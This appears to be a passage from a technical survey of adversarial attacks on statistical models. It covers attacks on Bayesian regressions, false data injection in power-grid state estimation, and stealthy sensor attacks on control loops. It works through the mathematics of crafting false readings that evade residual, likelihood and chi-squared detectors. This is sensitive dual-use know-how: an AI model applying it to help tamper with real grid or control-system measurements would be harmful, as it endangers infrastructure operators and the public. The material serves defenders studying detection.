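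Two of the four estimates move by about \$30,000, twice the largest change to any report. The last column of the table comes from a badly tuned run of another search method, which lowered all eleven reports by almost exactly \$15,000.

| Inferred value | True reports | Best attack found | All eleven reports lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuma | \$98,000 | \$88,000 | \$92,000 |
| Cochise | \$45,000 | \$75,000 | \$36,000 |
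| Apache | \$109,000 | \$77,000 | \$93,000 |
| La Paz | \$41,000 | \$48,000 | \$30,000 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 255 | 3.9 |

Lowering all four prices changes the estimates by about half as many dollars overall, but the KL divergence is 66 times smaller. Under the defender's model, the general level of the prices is somewhat uncertain, but there is very little uncertainty about how they compare with one another. The best attack exploits this by raising the estimate for Cochise and lowering the one for Apache. Its divergence of 255 corresponds to a shift of 22.6 remaining standard deviations, so one standard deviation in the direction of this attack is only about \$2,000, even though the prices are from sixteen years before the model's first data point.

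Random noise within the same cap produced a divergence of 109. This looks high for noise, and typical noise may well do less damage. In the paper's noisy record, all eleven reports move in the same direction as under the optimised attack, which independent, symmetric noise would do about once in 2,048 draws. The paper doesn't give the number of draws.

### One interest rate

In the loan test, the defender predicts an interest rate from seven facts about the borrower, including income, debts and credit limits. The attacker can change each by up to 10%. The best attack found changes six of them by the full 10% and lowers the predicted rate from 12.7% to 12.1%. The KL divergence is 0.007, compared with 0.0047 for noise.

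A cut of 0.6 percentage points matters to a borrower, and Caballero and colleagues point out that such differences add up over the life of a loan and over many loans. Yet the KL divergence is close to zero, because the seven facts predict the rate poorly. The reported shift and divergence imply that actual rates scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so the attack moves the estimate by only 0.12 of a standard deviation. The house-price and loan attacks show the effect of the ratio $\rho^2/(1-\rho^2)$ from the previous section at its two extremes. The house-price attack changes its estimates by 10% to 67% and the loan attack by 5%, but their divergences differ by a factor of more than 36,000.

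### A path that ends too early

The third defender tracks an object that moves about two units east and one unit north per time step. Sensors report its position at eleven moments, and the defender infers the true positions and speeds. The attacker can change each coordinate by up to a fraction $q$ of its value, so the allowance grows as the object moves away from the origin. At the last step, a 10% cap permits a change of 2 units east or west, compared with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the sensor's error.

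Caballero and colleagues plot the altered paths for two caps and three weights on impact, but give no divergences. With a weight of 0.1, the altered path stays close to the true one. With a 10% cap and a weight of 0.5, the object appears to take a different path at a similar speed. At a weight of 0.9, it appears to follow a similar path but stop much earlier, which implies a lower speed. With a 50% cap, the object appears slower at a weight of 0.5 and on a different path at 0.9. The attacker's measure of impact combines positions and speeds without favouring either, so a modest change in the weight can alter which of them the defender gets wrong.

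The slow path shows how a large error can look ordinary. Suppose the attacker lowers every coordinate by 10%. In the defender's model, the initial eastward speed has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the northward speed has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The false path implies speeds of about 1.8 and 0.9, each only 0.4 standard deviations below the mean. The measurements are also consistent with one another, so they look like those of a slightly slower object. But the final position is wrong by about ten times the sensor's standard deviation, which alone gives a KL divergence of roughly 50 or more.

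This test also shows how an attacker might choose the weights. Caballero and colleagues suggest that if a sensor has a resolution of one metre, changes of up to a metre may not arouse suspicion, so the attacker can cap changes at one metre and ignore plausibility. An attacker who allows changes of two metres needs the plausibility penalty.

### Would an alarm have sounded?

None of the three tests includes a detector. Caballero and colleagues conclude that the altered house prices remain plausible, but they report no alarm rate and no Mahalanobis distance for any record, true or altered. Their objective values add scaled impact to scaled plausibility after dropping the constants, so a reader can't recover the density from them. Their Pareto fronts show that plausibility falls as impact rises, but don't relate any attack to an alarm threshold.

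Judging roughly by the size of the damage, the attack on the house prices could in principle go undetected. If the true record were at the model's mean, an attack with a divergence of 255 could pass a density test with a 5% false-alarm rate only if the strongest canonical correlation between the reported and hidden prices were at least 0.98. Prices that rose together for most of seven years could easily be that closely correlated.

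The record from January 2000 is probably far from the mean, because Arizona houses cost far more in 2016–2023 than in 2000. The defender's estimates from the true reports also look like extrapolation, since Cochise and La Paz are estimated to be cheaper than any of the eleven counties with reported values. If the genuine record already lies outside the ellipsoid of records that pass the test, the test raises an alarm with or without an attack, and a defender who wants to use data from 2000 has to ignore it. The fitted means and covariances, which the paper leaves to its public code, would settle this because they determine how far the true and altered records lie from the mean. Until someone reports those distances, the house-price test is good evidence that the attack does damage but only weak evidence that it avoids detection.

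Caballero and colleagues concede that treating successive months as independent is probably unwise, but argue that the attack depends on how well the attacker knows the defender's model, not on whether the model is right. Their argument holds for the shift in the estimates but not for detection, because a badly fitted model will also misjudge genuine data.

The loan attack has a more basic problem, which is that it appears to produce an impossible percentage. The paper lists the share of credit lines without a delinquency sixth and the loan amount seventh, but the borrower's values for them, 28.0 and 92.9, make more sense the other way round, as a loan of \$28,000 and a share of 92.9%. If so, the best attack raises the share to 102.2%. A Gaussian gives that value a reasonable density, but any form that checks its entries would reject it.

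### An attacker who has to guess the parameters

For the grey-box attacker, Caballero and colleagues average the weighted objective over a prior distribution for the defender's parameters, mainly by sample average approximation. They draw many sets of parameters from the prior, compute the quadratic objective for each, average the coefficients and solve the result as a white-box problem. With 10,000 samples, this took about ten seconds for the house prices and 21 seconds for the loan. They also tried methods that adjust the attack as new samples arrive, but these were slower and needed careful tuning.

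In the house-price test, the prior is centred on the true means and covariances but is very vague. The attack with 10,000 samples reaches a divergence of 257, slightly more than the white-box attack, and produces almost the same four estimates. Even with 25 samples, it reaches 256. In the loan test, the prior for the regression coefficients is also centred on the true values, but the attack with 10,000 samples reaches a divergence of only 0.00055, less than a tenth of the white-box figure and about an eighth of the divergence from noise. The predicted rate falls to 12.5% instead of 12.1%.

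The difference comes from what averaging does to the objective. The paper samples because it finds no convenient formula for some of the terms, but for the house-price prior the average has an exact form. It isn't in the paper, but follows from the paper's expressions for the expected matrices, because impact depends only on $z-z'$:

$$\mathbb{E}[I(z)]=17\,I(z)+4\cdot\tfrac12(z-z')^{T}\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1}(z-z'),\qquad \mathbb{E}[D(z)]=13\,D(z)+\text{constant}.$$

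On the right, $I$, $D$ and $\Sigma_{ZZ}$ are those of the true model. The large factors arise because both objectives depend on inverse covariances, and the average of an inverse exceeds the inverse of the average. The extra term in the expected impact matters more. It increases with any improbable change to the evidence, even one that doesn't affect the hidden prices, because the change would affect them under some of the parameters the attacker considers possible. When the evidence strongly predicts the hidden values, the first term is far larger and the attacker ends up with nearly the right attack.

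In the loan test, the extra term takes over. Write $\delta$ for the change in the seven facts and $\hat\beta$ for the true coefficients. Under the paper's prior, the expected impact is

$$\mathbb{E}[I]=(\hat\beta^{T}\delta)^2+\tfrac12\|\delta\|^2.$$

For the white-box attack, the first term is about 0.4 and the second about 115. The attacker's knowledge of the coefficients therefore hardly matters, and any large numerical change raises the expected impact. The prior gives each coefficient a standard deviation of about 0.8, which is so vague that an attacker who holds it believes a \$9,000 change in income could easily move the rate by seven percentage points in either direction. The result also did not stabilize as the number of samples grew. The altered credit balance was at the bottom of its range with 500 samples, at the top with 2,500 and at the bottom again with 10,000.

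For the moving object, the attacker's beliefs about the variances are again right on average, but the inverse variances they imply average twice the true values. The resulting attacks push the path north and reduce its eastward progress at every weight and cap, whereas the white-box attacker switches between making the speed wrong and making the path wrong.

Caballero and colleagues also gave the house-price attacker other priors. The table shows the KL divergence of each attack under the defender's true model.

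| Attacker's beliefs | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Right on average | 257 |
| Right on average, slightly less vague | 258 |
| Each county has additional variation of its own | 58 |
| Average prices are half their true size | 310 |
| Average prices are twice their true size | 38 |
| None (random noise) | 109 |

The two priors with wrong average prices also understate the variances, but this doesn't hurt the attacker, because multiplying the whole covariance matrix by a constant scales impact and detectability equally and doesn't change the best attack. The wrong averages must therefore account for the difference, either directly or through the way the paper scales its weights. The prior with additional variation fails because it weakens the correlations between counties, which the white-box attack exploits.

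Two of the wrong priors led to attacks weaker than noise, but another led to an attack that did more damage than the white-box attack. A white-box attacker gives up some damage to keep the record plausible, and an attacker with the wrong averages misjudges how much to give up. The more damaging attack may be easier to detect, but the paper doesn't report its plausibility under the true model.

### Keeping the parameters secret

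Caballero and colleagues infer from these results that hiding a model's parameters "may be a defense in its own right". They add that an attacker would gain from an insider at the lender, so the lender should guard against insiders.

The loan test is the main evidence that secrecy protects a defender, but it is weak evidence. It compares an attacker who knows everything with one who has almost no idea how income affects interest rates, whereas a real fraudster could fit a regression to past loans. The loan data come from a public Lending Club file, and Zillow publishes the house prices, so in both cases an outsider could fit much the same model as the defender. Secrecy protects a defender only to the extent that the data behind the model are also hard to obtain or imitate.

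Arce and colleagues tested attackers with more realistic gaps in their knowledge in the wine example. This time the winery aimed to raise the expected value of a bottle from 1.4 to 3, and the limit on the size of the change was the same for every attacker. An attacker who had the agency's data but didn't know the design of its neural network did almost as well as one with full knowledge. One who knew only the seven most informative of the eleven measurements missed the target by 0.43, and one with a third of the training data missed it by 0.73. The attack nearly failed only when the attacker was limited to the seven least informative measurements, missing the target by 1.36.

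Their supplement contains a case in which secrecy worked better. In a simple regression on synthetic data, the attacker had the wrong prior and a different dataset generated by the same process. Small attacks on the average prediction still did about as well as with full knowledge, but larger ones did worse. Attempts to quadruple the variance of a prediction failed at every attack size, though this aim is demanding because the variance depends on where the defender's training points lie. Arce and colleagues call obscurity one of several "partial solutions", which fits the evidence better than calling it a standalone defence. Obscurity makes an attack less precise, and helps most against an attacker who needs details that similar data can't supply.

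### Inferring the input behind the report

A defender can also stop taking the evidence at face value. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, treat the reported input $x'$ as a possibly corrupted version of an unknown clean input $x$. The defender specifies a channel $p(x'\mid x)$, a probability distribution for what an attacker would report when the truth is $x$. Bayes' rule combines it with the distribution of clean inputs, and the defender averages the prediction over every clean input that might lie behind the report:

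$$p(y\mid x')=\int p(y\mid x)\,p(x\mid x')\,dx,\qquad p(x\mid x')\propto p(x'\mid x)\,p(x).$$

This requires clean training data, a channel that resembles the real attacker, and an outcome $y$ that depends on the true input rather than the report. The simpler version also assumes that a suspicious input carries no new information about the model's parameters. An online version drops this assumption and gives more weight to parameters that explain the input better.

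The paper works through a case with one Gaussian variable, and its formulas apply to the previous section's example with correlation 0.9. Suppose the defender assumes that the channel adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best guess at the clean input is then half the reported value. A false report of 2, when the truth is 0, moves the estimate of $Y$ to 0.9 instead of 1.8. The defender is also less certain, so the error, measured in remaining standard deviations, falls from 4.1 to 1.2. However, the defender also halves honest reports, which roughly doubles the mean squared error when there is no attack. An attacker can still mislead the defender by reflecting the input. If the truth is 1 and the attacker reports −1, the estimate is −0.45 when it should be 0.9, because under the assumed channel the true value is more likely to have the same sign as the report.

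A defender could avoid most of that loss by assuming that attacks are rare, but would then have little reason to suspect a report that looks ordinary and would largely believe it. An attacker who makes the evidence plausible therefore weakens this defence as well as the density test.

In experiments, Arce and colleagues replaced the integral with a weighted average over training examples. They compared this with training the model on a mixture of noise and simulated attacks and then using each input unchanged at test time. The table shows results on handwritten digits, wine quality and Californian house prices. The attack takes repeated small steps that increase the model's error, up to a limit on the total change.

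| Defence | Digits: accuracy, clean / attacked | Wine: error, clean / attacked | California: error, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% / 6% | 0.75 / 15.19 | 0.20 / 0.43 |
| Infer the clean input (online version) | 89% / 81% | 1.11 / 1.11 | 0.44 / 0.44 |
| Train on simulated attacks | 97% / 70% | 0.74 / 1.09 | 0.23 / 0.52 |

Inferring the clean input gave the best accuracy on attacked digits but lowered accuracy on clean ones by seven points, which Arce and colleagues attribute to too much smoothing. On wine, the defended model's error was the same with and without an attack, but it was nearly 50% higher than the undefended model's error on clean data. The predictions may be this stable because they hardly use the input. The Californian results are the least encouraging, since the defended model did no better on clean data than the undefended one did under attack. The defence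 helped there only against a stronger attack that also targeted the model's uncertainty, reducing the error from 0.76 to 0.45.

The method is slow for large inputs because the defender has to evaluate the channel for many possible clean inputs each time. With five sets of parameters and 100 training examples, a prediction for one digit took about 2.5 seconds instead of 1.6 milliseconds. For wine it took 3.4 milliseconds instead of 0.6, so the delay would matter less with only a few variables, such as the eleven county prices. All these attacks limited the size of the change but not its plausibility. The defence has not been tested against false evidence chosen to look probable.

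## False measurements in power grids and control loops

The operator of a power grid has to infer most of what is happening in it from meter readings. The meters measure how much power enters the grid at each bus (a point where lines, generators and customers connect) and how much flows along each line. A program uses these readings to estimate the grid's state, which consists mainly of the voltage angles at the buses. An attacker who alters the readings can therefore mislead the operator about the grid's state.

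### False data that leave the residual unchanged

In the linear approximation that most of this literature uses, the readings are

$$z = Hx + e,$$

where $x$ is the state, $e$ is sensor noise and the matrix $H$ records how each reading responds to each state variable. If all meters are equally accurate, the least-squares estimate is $\hat x=(H^TH)^{-1}H^Tz$. The residual $r=z-H\hat x$ is the part of the readings that the estimate cannot explain, and the standard alarm sounds when it is large.

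In 2011, Liu, Ning and Reiter described a class of false data that this alarm cannot detect. Suppose the attacker adds $Hc$ to the readings $z$, for any vector $c$. Least squares applied to $Hc$ returns exactly $c$, so the estimate becomes $\hat x+c$. The new residual, $z+Hc-H(\hat x+c)$, equals the old one, $z-H\hat x$. The attacker can therefore shift the estimate by an arbitrary amount without changing the residual, as *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) states.

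When three identical lines join three buses in a loop, the flow from bus 1 to bus 3 must equal the flow from 1 to 2 plus the flow from 2 to 3, so genuine readings might be 50, 30 and 20 megawatts. If the attacker adds 10 to the first two readings, they become 60, 40 and 20. These still add up, and they are what the meters would show if the voltage angle at bus 1 were higher. If the attacker adds 10 to only one reading, the readings no longer add up, and each meter has a residual of about 3.3 megawatts.

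The residual test therefore checks whether the readings agree with one another, but not whether the state they describe is likely. An attacker who knows $H$ and controls the right meters faces no trade-off, because impact can grow without limit while detectability stays at zero.

Real alternating-current grids are nonlinear, but *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that residual tests may still fail whenever the false readings satisfy the nonlinear power-flow equations. Xiao and Weng construct such readings from data and the general form of those equations. They describe residual tests as the main form of detection now in use.

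### What a prior over grid states changes

An operator with historical data also knows which states are usual. Esnaola, Perlaza and Sun (2021), in *Data-Injection Attacks*, give the state a Gaussian prior with covariance $\Sigma_{XX}$, so that normal readings have covariance

$$\Sigma_{YY}=H\Sigma_{XX}H^T+\sigma^2\mathbf 1,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the sensor noise. They assume the worst case for the attacker, in which the operator knows the attack vector $a$ and only has to decide whether someone has used it. The best test compares the likelihood of the readings with and without the attack. Its power depends on $a$ only through the Mahalanobis length $d=\sqrt{a^T\Sigma_{YY}^{-1}a}$. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test catches 26% of attacks of length 1, 64% of attacks of length 2 and 91% of attacks of length 3.

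This length is positive for every attack, including those of the form $Hc$. For these, if $H$ has full column rank,

$$d^2=c^T\left(\Sigma_{XX}+\sigma^2(H^TH)^{-1}\right)^{-1}c.$$

When the noise is small, $d$ is the size of the false change in state relative to how much the state normally varies. A false change of three standard deviations is now easy to detect, while one of half a standard deviation is still very hard to detect. The prior limits $c$, which restores the trade-off that the residual test lacks.

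Esnaola and colleagues then find the fixed attack that is hardest to detect among those that move the estimate by a required amount. It lies along the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from $H$ and the two covariances. That eigenvector is the squared-error counterpart of the canonical direction that gave the best attack on a general Gaussian model.

### Random attacks that destroy information

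A fixed attack shifts the estimate in a direction the operator might learn to recognise. Sun, Esnaola and colleagues (2018), in *Stealth Attacks on the Smart Grid*, study an attacker who instead adds random Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma_{AA}$, drawn without looking at the current readings. The aim is to make the readings less informative, so they measure what is left with the mutual information between the state and the altered readings $Y_A$. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

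$$I(X;Y)=\mathrm{KL}(P_{XY}\,\|\,P_XP_Y).$$

It is zero when the readings carry no information about the state. For a single Gaussian state variable, it is half the logarithm of the factor by which the reading reduces the operator's variance. The attacker minimises

$$I(X;Y_A)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{Y_A}\,\|\,P_Y),$$

where the second term measures how far the altered readings depart from the normal distribution. As before, $\lambda$ is the price on detectability.

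With $\lambda=1$, the two terms combine into one divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P_{XY_A}\|P_XP_Y)$. It measures the distance from the attacker's ideal, in which the readings have their normal distribution but are independent of the grid's real state. An attacker who could overwrite the readings could achieve this by sending a genuine record from another day, at least against a defender who judges each record separately. The trade-off arises in this model because the attacker can only add noise, and must do so without knowing the grid's state.

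According to Sun and colleagues, the optimal covariance for every $\lambda\ge1$ is $H\Sigma_{XX}H^T/\lambda$, a scaled copy of the covariance of the noise-free readings. This is correct at $\lambda=1$ but not above it. Consider one principal direction of $H\Sigma_{XX}H^T$, in which the signal has variance $s$ and the attack has variance $v$. Setting the derivative of the cost to zero gives

$$v\,(v+\sigma^2)=\frac{s\,(s+\sigma^2)}{\lambda}.$$

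The solution is $v=s$ when $\lambda=1$, and it approaches $s/\sqrt\lambda$, not $s/\lambda$, as the noise goes to zero. *Information Theoretic Data Injection Attacks with Sparsity Constraints* (Ye, Esnaola and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for an attack on a single sensor that agrees with this equation, but also repeats the earlier formula for attacks on all sensors.

The error makes the attack more cautious than the attacker's weights justify. In one dimension, the published attack is still on the Pareto front, because it is optimal for some higher $\lambda$. With several directions it usually isn't, because that higher $\lambda$ differs between directions. Sun and colleagues also point out that the attacker need not know the noise variance, but after the correction this is true only at $\lambda=1$.

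### One reading with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10

Let the signal have variance 10 and the noise variance 1, so that normal readings have variance 11. Without an attack, a reading carries $\tfrac12\log 11=1.20$ nats about the state (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). An attack of variance $v$ leaves

$$I=\tfrac12\log\frac{11+v}{1+v},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P_{Y_A}\|P_Y)=\tfrac12\left(\frac{v}{11}-\log\left(1+\frac{v}{11}\right)\right).$$

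The table compares three attacks. Its last two columns assume a 5% false-alarm rate, and the last one assumes that the readings are independent.

| Attack | Variance | Information destroyed (nats) | KL divergence | Attacked readings flagged | Readings needed to detect 99% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=1$ | 10 | 0.88 | 0.131 | 15.6% | about 80 |
| $\lambda=10$, true optimum | 2.85 | 0.56 | 0.014 | 8.1% | about 600 |
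| $\lambda=10$, published formula | 1 | 0.30 | 0.002 | 6.1% | about 4,200 |

Under the published formula, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 divides the KL divergence by 67 but leaves about a third of the damage. The true optimum for $\lambda=10$ is less cautious and keeps nearly two-thirds of the damage while dividing the divergence by nine. (The published attack, with variance 1, would be optimal at $\lambda=55$.)

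Either way, the attacker gives up little damage and becomes much harder to detect. For small $v$, the attack destroys about $0.45v$ of information, and the KL divergence is about $v^2/484$. Halving the attack's variance halves its impact and quarters its detectability, so the ratio of impact to detectability rises without limit as the attack gets weaker. In contrast, the ratio was the same for attacks of every size when the attacker moved Gaussian evidence away from its mean.

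The difference comes from both measures. Added noise harms the operator in proportion to its variance. But the operator doesn't know the sign of any one change and can only notice that the readings are more spread out than usual. The weakest attack in the table increases the variance by 9%, which is hard to see in a small sample.

### Which KL divergence limits detection

KL divergence is not symmetric, so its direction matters. Sun and colleagues justify their choice with the Chernoff-Stein lemma, which concerns a test between two hypotheses with many independent observations. If the test must keep the probability of wrongly rejecting the first hypothesis below a fixed level, the smallest achievable probability of wrongly accepting it falls like $e^{-kD}$ with $k$ observations, where $D$ is the KL divergence *from the first hypothesis to the second*, $\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{first}}\|P_{\text{second}})$.

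An operator normally caps the false-alarm rate, so the first hypothesis is that the grid is normal, and the exponent for missed attacks is $\mathrm{KL}(P_Y\|P_{Y_A})$. The attacker in the 2018 paper minimises the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(P_{Y_A}\|P_Y)$. The mismatch seems to come from an earlier version, *Information-Theoretic Attacks in the Smart Grid* (Sun, Esnaola and colleagues, 2017), which takes "attack" as the first hypothesis. The 2018 paper swaps the hypotheses but keeps the divergence. Under the 2017 labelling, that divergence is the right one for the lemma, but it gives the rate at which false alarms disappear when the operator caps the share of missed attacks.

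The two directions give 0.131 and 0.085 for the strongest attack in the table, and 0.0019 and 0.0018 for the weakest. The published measure therefore overstates how quickly an operator with a capped false-alarm rate would find the strongest attack. The error matters little to an attacker who cares about stealth, because the two directions nearly agree for small changes.

By Pinsker's inequality, a test's probability of detecting an attack can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the total divergence, taken in either direction. This bound holds for any number of observations. If $D$ is 0.002, the difference is at most about three percentage points.

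### Results on model grids

Sun and colleagues tested the attack on standard IEEE model grids with 14, 30 and 118 buses, using signal-to-noise ratios of 10 and 20 decibels (factors of 10 and 100). They had introduced the weight $\lambda$ because the original attack, with $\lambda=1$, was too easy to detect. As $\lambda$ rose, the detection probability at first fell roughly in proportion to $\log\lambda$. They prove an upper bound on this probability that falls exponentially for large $\lambda$, but in the simulations the bound was more than ten times too high. Detection fell faster on the 30-bus grid than on the 118-bus grid, and the attack lost less of its impact on the smaller grid. Strong correlation between state variables helped the attacker, especially on the larger grid.

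Their formula can also be used to roughly calculate the detection probability. A 30-bus grid has 29 independent voltage angles. If the sensor noise is negligible, the published attack multiplies the variance of the readings by $1+1/\lambda$ in 29 directions. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate then detects 85% of attacks from a single set of readings when $\lambda=1$, 50% when $\lambda=2$ and 11% when $\lambda=10$. These rates are much higher than in the one-reading example because the test combines evidence from all 29 directions.

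The simulations probably make stealth look easier than it is, because they fix the likelihood-ratio threshold at 2 rather than fixing the false-alarm rate. In the one-reading example, this threshold flags 13.5% of readings under the strongest attack and 0.006% under the weakest. But the false-alarm rate also falls, from 3.9% to 0.003%, because the distributions of normal and attacked readings become so similar that hardly any reading is twice as probable under one as under the other. If the operator kept the false-alarm rate at 5%, detection would fall only from 15.6% to 6.1%.

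The attacker also has to know the grid's operating point, since $H$ depends on it. When Sun and colleagues gave the attacker a wrong operating point on the 14- and 30-bus grids, the attack destroyed less information, but its detection probability changed little and sometimes fell.

### Attacks on a few sensors

All of this assumes that the attacker can reach every meter. Ye and colleagues (2020) solve the problem exactly for an attack on one meter. The best target is the meter with the smallest diagonal entry in $\Sigma_{YY}^{-1}$. The reciprocal of that entry is the variance of the meter's reading once all the other readings are known, so this is the meter whose reading is hardest to predict from the others.

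To target more than one meter, the attacker adds meters one at a time and gives each its own independent noise. On the 30-bus grid, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, the information left to the operator fell roughly linearly as the number of targets grew. The detection probability rose slowly, then jumped at a critical number of meters. That number was the same for $\lambda=2$ and $\lambda=30$, which suggests that it depends on the grid's layout. With $\lambda=2$, the detection probability stayed above 1% even with few meters.

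As with the neighbouring house prices, false meter readings are harder to detect when they follow the correlations the operator expects, so independent noise is a poor choice for the attacker. *Stealth Data Injection Attacks with Sparsity Constraints* (Ye, Esnaola and colleagues, 2022) lets the noise be correlated across meters, which requires the attacker to coordinate the compromised sites. On the 9- and 14-bus grids, the coordinated attack destroyed more information than the independent one and was less likely to be detected. Compromising more meters improved the independent attack only slightly. With coordination, the gap in performance between a partial attack and an attack on every meter shrank exponentially with the number of compromised meters.

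Defenders can use the one-meter result to decide which meters to protect first. *An information theoretic vulnerability metric for data integrity attacks on smart grids* (Ye, Esnaola and colleagues, 2022) ranks meters by how much an attack on each would lower the objective the attacker is trying to minimize. On the 9- and 30-bus grids, meters that measure the power entering at a bus were far more vulnerable than meters that measure the flow along a line. This is probably because the power entering at a bus is the sum of several line flows, so predicting it from other meters combines the noise of several readings. When no meter has been compromised yet, the most vulnerable meter is the same for every value of $\lambda$, so the operator can identify it without guessing how cautious the attacker is.

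### Detection over many readings

A grid produces new readings continually, so evidence of an attack accumulates. If readings are independent, their KL divergences add. Shifting a reading by $a$ standard deviations contributes $a^2/2$, so $k$ equal shifts contribute $ka^2/2$. To keep the total constant, the attacker must shrink each shift in proportion to $1/\sqrt k$. A single shift of one standard deviation, a hundred shifts of 0.1 and ten thousand shifts of 0.01 are all equally detectable, with a 26% chance of detection at a 5% false-alarm rate.

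For random noise over $k$ readings, the variance has to shrink as $1/\sqrt k$, because the noise's detectability grows with the square of the variance. Suppose the attacker in the one-reading example accepts a total divergence of 0.1, which limits any test's advantage to at most 22 percentage points. Over 10,000 readings, the attack can destroy about 305 nats, or 2.5% of the information. Over a million readings, it can destroy about ten times as much, 3,150 nats, but that is only 0.26% of the information.

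Bash, Goeckel and Towsley proved the same law in 2013 for sending a message without anyone noticing the transmission. Over $n$ uses of a noisy channel, a sender can hide a number of bits proportional to $\sqrt n$ while a listener does little better than guess. A sender who tries to send more will either be noticed or fail to get the message through reliably. The law again holds because the signal's power must fall as $1/\sqrt n$, and the number of bits per use is proportional to the power when the signal is weak.

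The square-root law suits an attack with a planned end. For a control loop that may run indefinitely, Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta proposed a limit on the rate at which evidence accumulates. They call an attack $\varepsilon$-stealthy if no detector that keeps its share of missed attacks below a fixed level can make its false-alarm rate fall exponentially faster than $e^{-\varepsilon k}$ over $k$ steps. This is the setting in which $\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{attacked}}\|P_{\text{normal}})$ is the correct Chernoff-Stein exponent. If the attack multiplies the variance of an independent Gaussian signal by $q$, the rate is

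$$\varepsilon=\tfrac12\,(q-1-\log q).$$

For small $\varepsilon$ this gives $q\approx1+2\sqrt\varepsilon$, so an attacker who cuts the detection rate to a hundredth still keeps a tenth of the added variance. A rate of 0.002 allows about 9% more variance. But any constant positive rate eventually reveals the attack, after about 4,200 readings at a rate of 0.002.

### An attacker who sees the readings first

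These limits apply to an attacker who chooses the changes without seeing the data. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples* (Smirnov, 2024) shows how much changes when the attacker sees all the data first. The genuine data are $n$ independent standard normal values. The attacker may raise or lower each value by a fixed amount $a$ or leave it alone. The defender knows $a$ and the minimum share of values that the attacker must alter.

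Detection depends on whether the share left unchanged is below a threshold,

$$G(a)=\frac4\pi\sum_{k\ge0}\frac{(-1)^k}{2k+1}\exp\left(-\frac{(2k+1)^2\pi^2}{2a^2}\right).$$

If the attacker must leave clearly less than a fraction $G(a)$ of the measurements unchanged, some test has error rates that both approach zero as the number of measurements $n$ grows. If the attacker can leave slightly more than $G(a)$ unchanged, no test does better than guessing in the limit. This threshold is about 0.9% when $a$ is one standard deviation, 37% when it is two and 73% when it is three. An attacker can therefore shift almost 99% of a long series by one standard deviation, and no test will detect the attack much better than guessing.

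The successful test divides the number line into bins of width $a$. Moving a value by $a$ takes it from an even-numbered bin to an odd-numbered one, or the reverse. The bin centred on the mean is even, so genuine values fall in even bins slightly more often. An attack that alters enough values changes that proportion. The undetectable attack moves each value up, down or not at all, with probabilities that depend on the value. Smirnov chooses these probabilities so that the altered values, like the genuine ones, are independent standard normals, so the attacker does not need to know which test the defender uses.

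When the attacker has to move every value, the permitted size depends on what the attacker knows:

| Changes to $n$ values | Undetectable size shrinks roughly as | Approximate size for a million values, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| The same shift each time | $1/\sqrt n$ | 0.001 |
| Random signs, chosen blindly | $n^{-1/4}$ | 0.03 |
| Signs chosen after seeing the values | $1/\sqrt{\log n}$ | 0.5 |

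If an attacker uses Smirnov's construction to move a million values by half a standard deviation each, the false-alarm and missed-attack rates of any test add up to at least 0.996. If the attacker instead chose the signs of the shifts without looking at the values, a test on the average squared value would need only several hundred values to detect shifts of the same size.

Smirnov also considers an attacker whose changes must have a fixed total length $R$, the square root of the sum of their squares. The attacker can rotate the whole data vector, which preserves its distribution and allows changes that average almost two standard deviations per value. The undetectable attack on a Gaussian model, which reflects the evidence through the mean, is the extreme case of this rotation.

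The result makes only some kinds of damage undetectable. The altered series keeps its distribution, so its average and variance stay correct. The attack therefore ruins a decision that depends on individual readings but not an estimate of the long-run mean. The result also assumes that the genuine readings are independent and exactly normal, but real readings from a grid or a machine depend on earlier ones. A defender can use that dependence to predict each reading.

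### Prediction errors in a control loop

A controller that steers a vehicle or regulates a process usually predicts its sensor measurements. For a linear system, the standard method is a Kalman filter, which predicts each measurement from a model of the system and then uses the actual measurement to correct its estimate of the system's state. The difference between the measurement and the prediction is called the innovation. If the model is right and there is no attack, the innovations are pure noise.

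False measurements can do lasting damage in a control loop because the controller acts on estimates computed from them. *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025) applies the grid attack to this setting. It still uses the KL divergence of the measurements as the penalty for detectability, but measures damage by how far the attack moves the long-run distribution of the process and of the controller's estimates.

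Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems*, look at the whole path instead of the long run. Their attacker can push the system itself with a force $\rho_t$ and add a false offset $\tau_t$ to the sensor readings. The controller doesn't suspect an attack. It keeps running its normal filter, whose estimate of the state drifts away from the one an informed observer would make. If $\Delta_t$ is the gap between the two estimates, the attack gives the innovations an expected drift of $H\Delta_t+\tau_t$. For a sensor with noise variance $\sigma_W^2$, the average log-likelihood ratio between attacked and normal innovations is

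$$S=\frac12\,\mathbb E\int_0^T\frac{(H\Delta_t+\tau_t)^2}{\sigma_W^2}\,dt.$$

This is again the KL divergence from the attacked distribution to the normal one. Zhou and Hu call $S$ the "stealthiness" of the attack, although a higher value means that the attack is easier to detect.

The chi-squared detector adds up squared innovations. When the time steps are very short, noise dominates each squared innovation, and the detector misses a steady drift. The likelihood test can still detect the drift because it also uses the drift's direction, but this advantage depends on knowing what drift to look for.

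The formula for $S$ also implies that an attacker can avoid detection by pushing the system off course and setting $\tau_t=-H\Delta_t$, so that the sensors report what they would have shown without the push. The innovations then have no drift, and no test based on them can detect the attack. This is the control-loop version of adding $Hc$ to the readings of a grid. A false sensor offset alone always leaves a trace, and so does a push alone, unless it affects only parts of the state that the sensors don't observe.

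If hiding is free, detectability can't limit the damage. Zhou and Hu therefore add a cost for the push, and the attacker minimises

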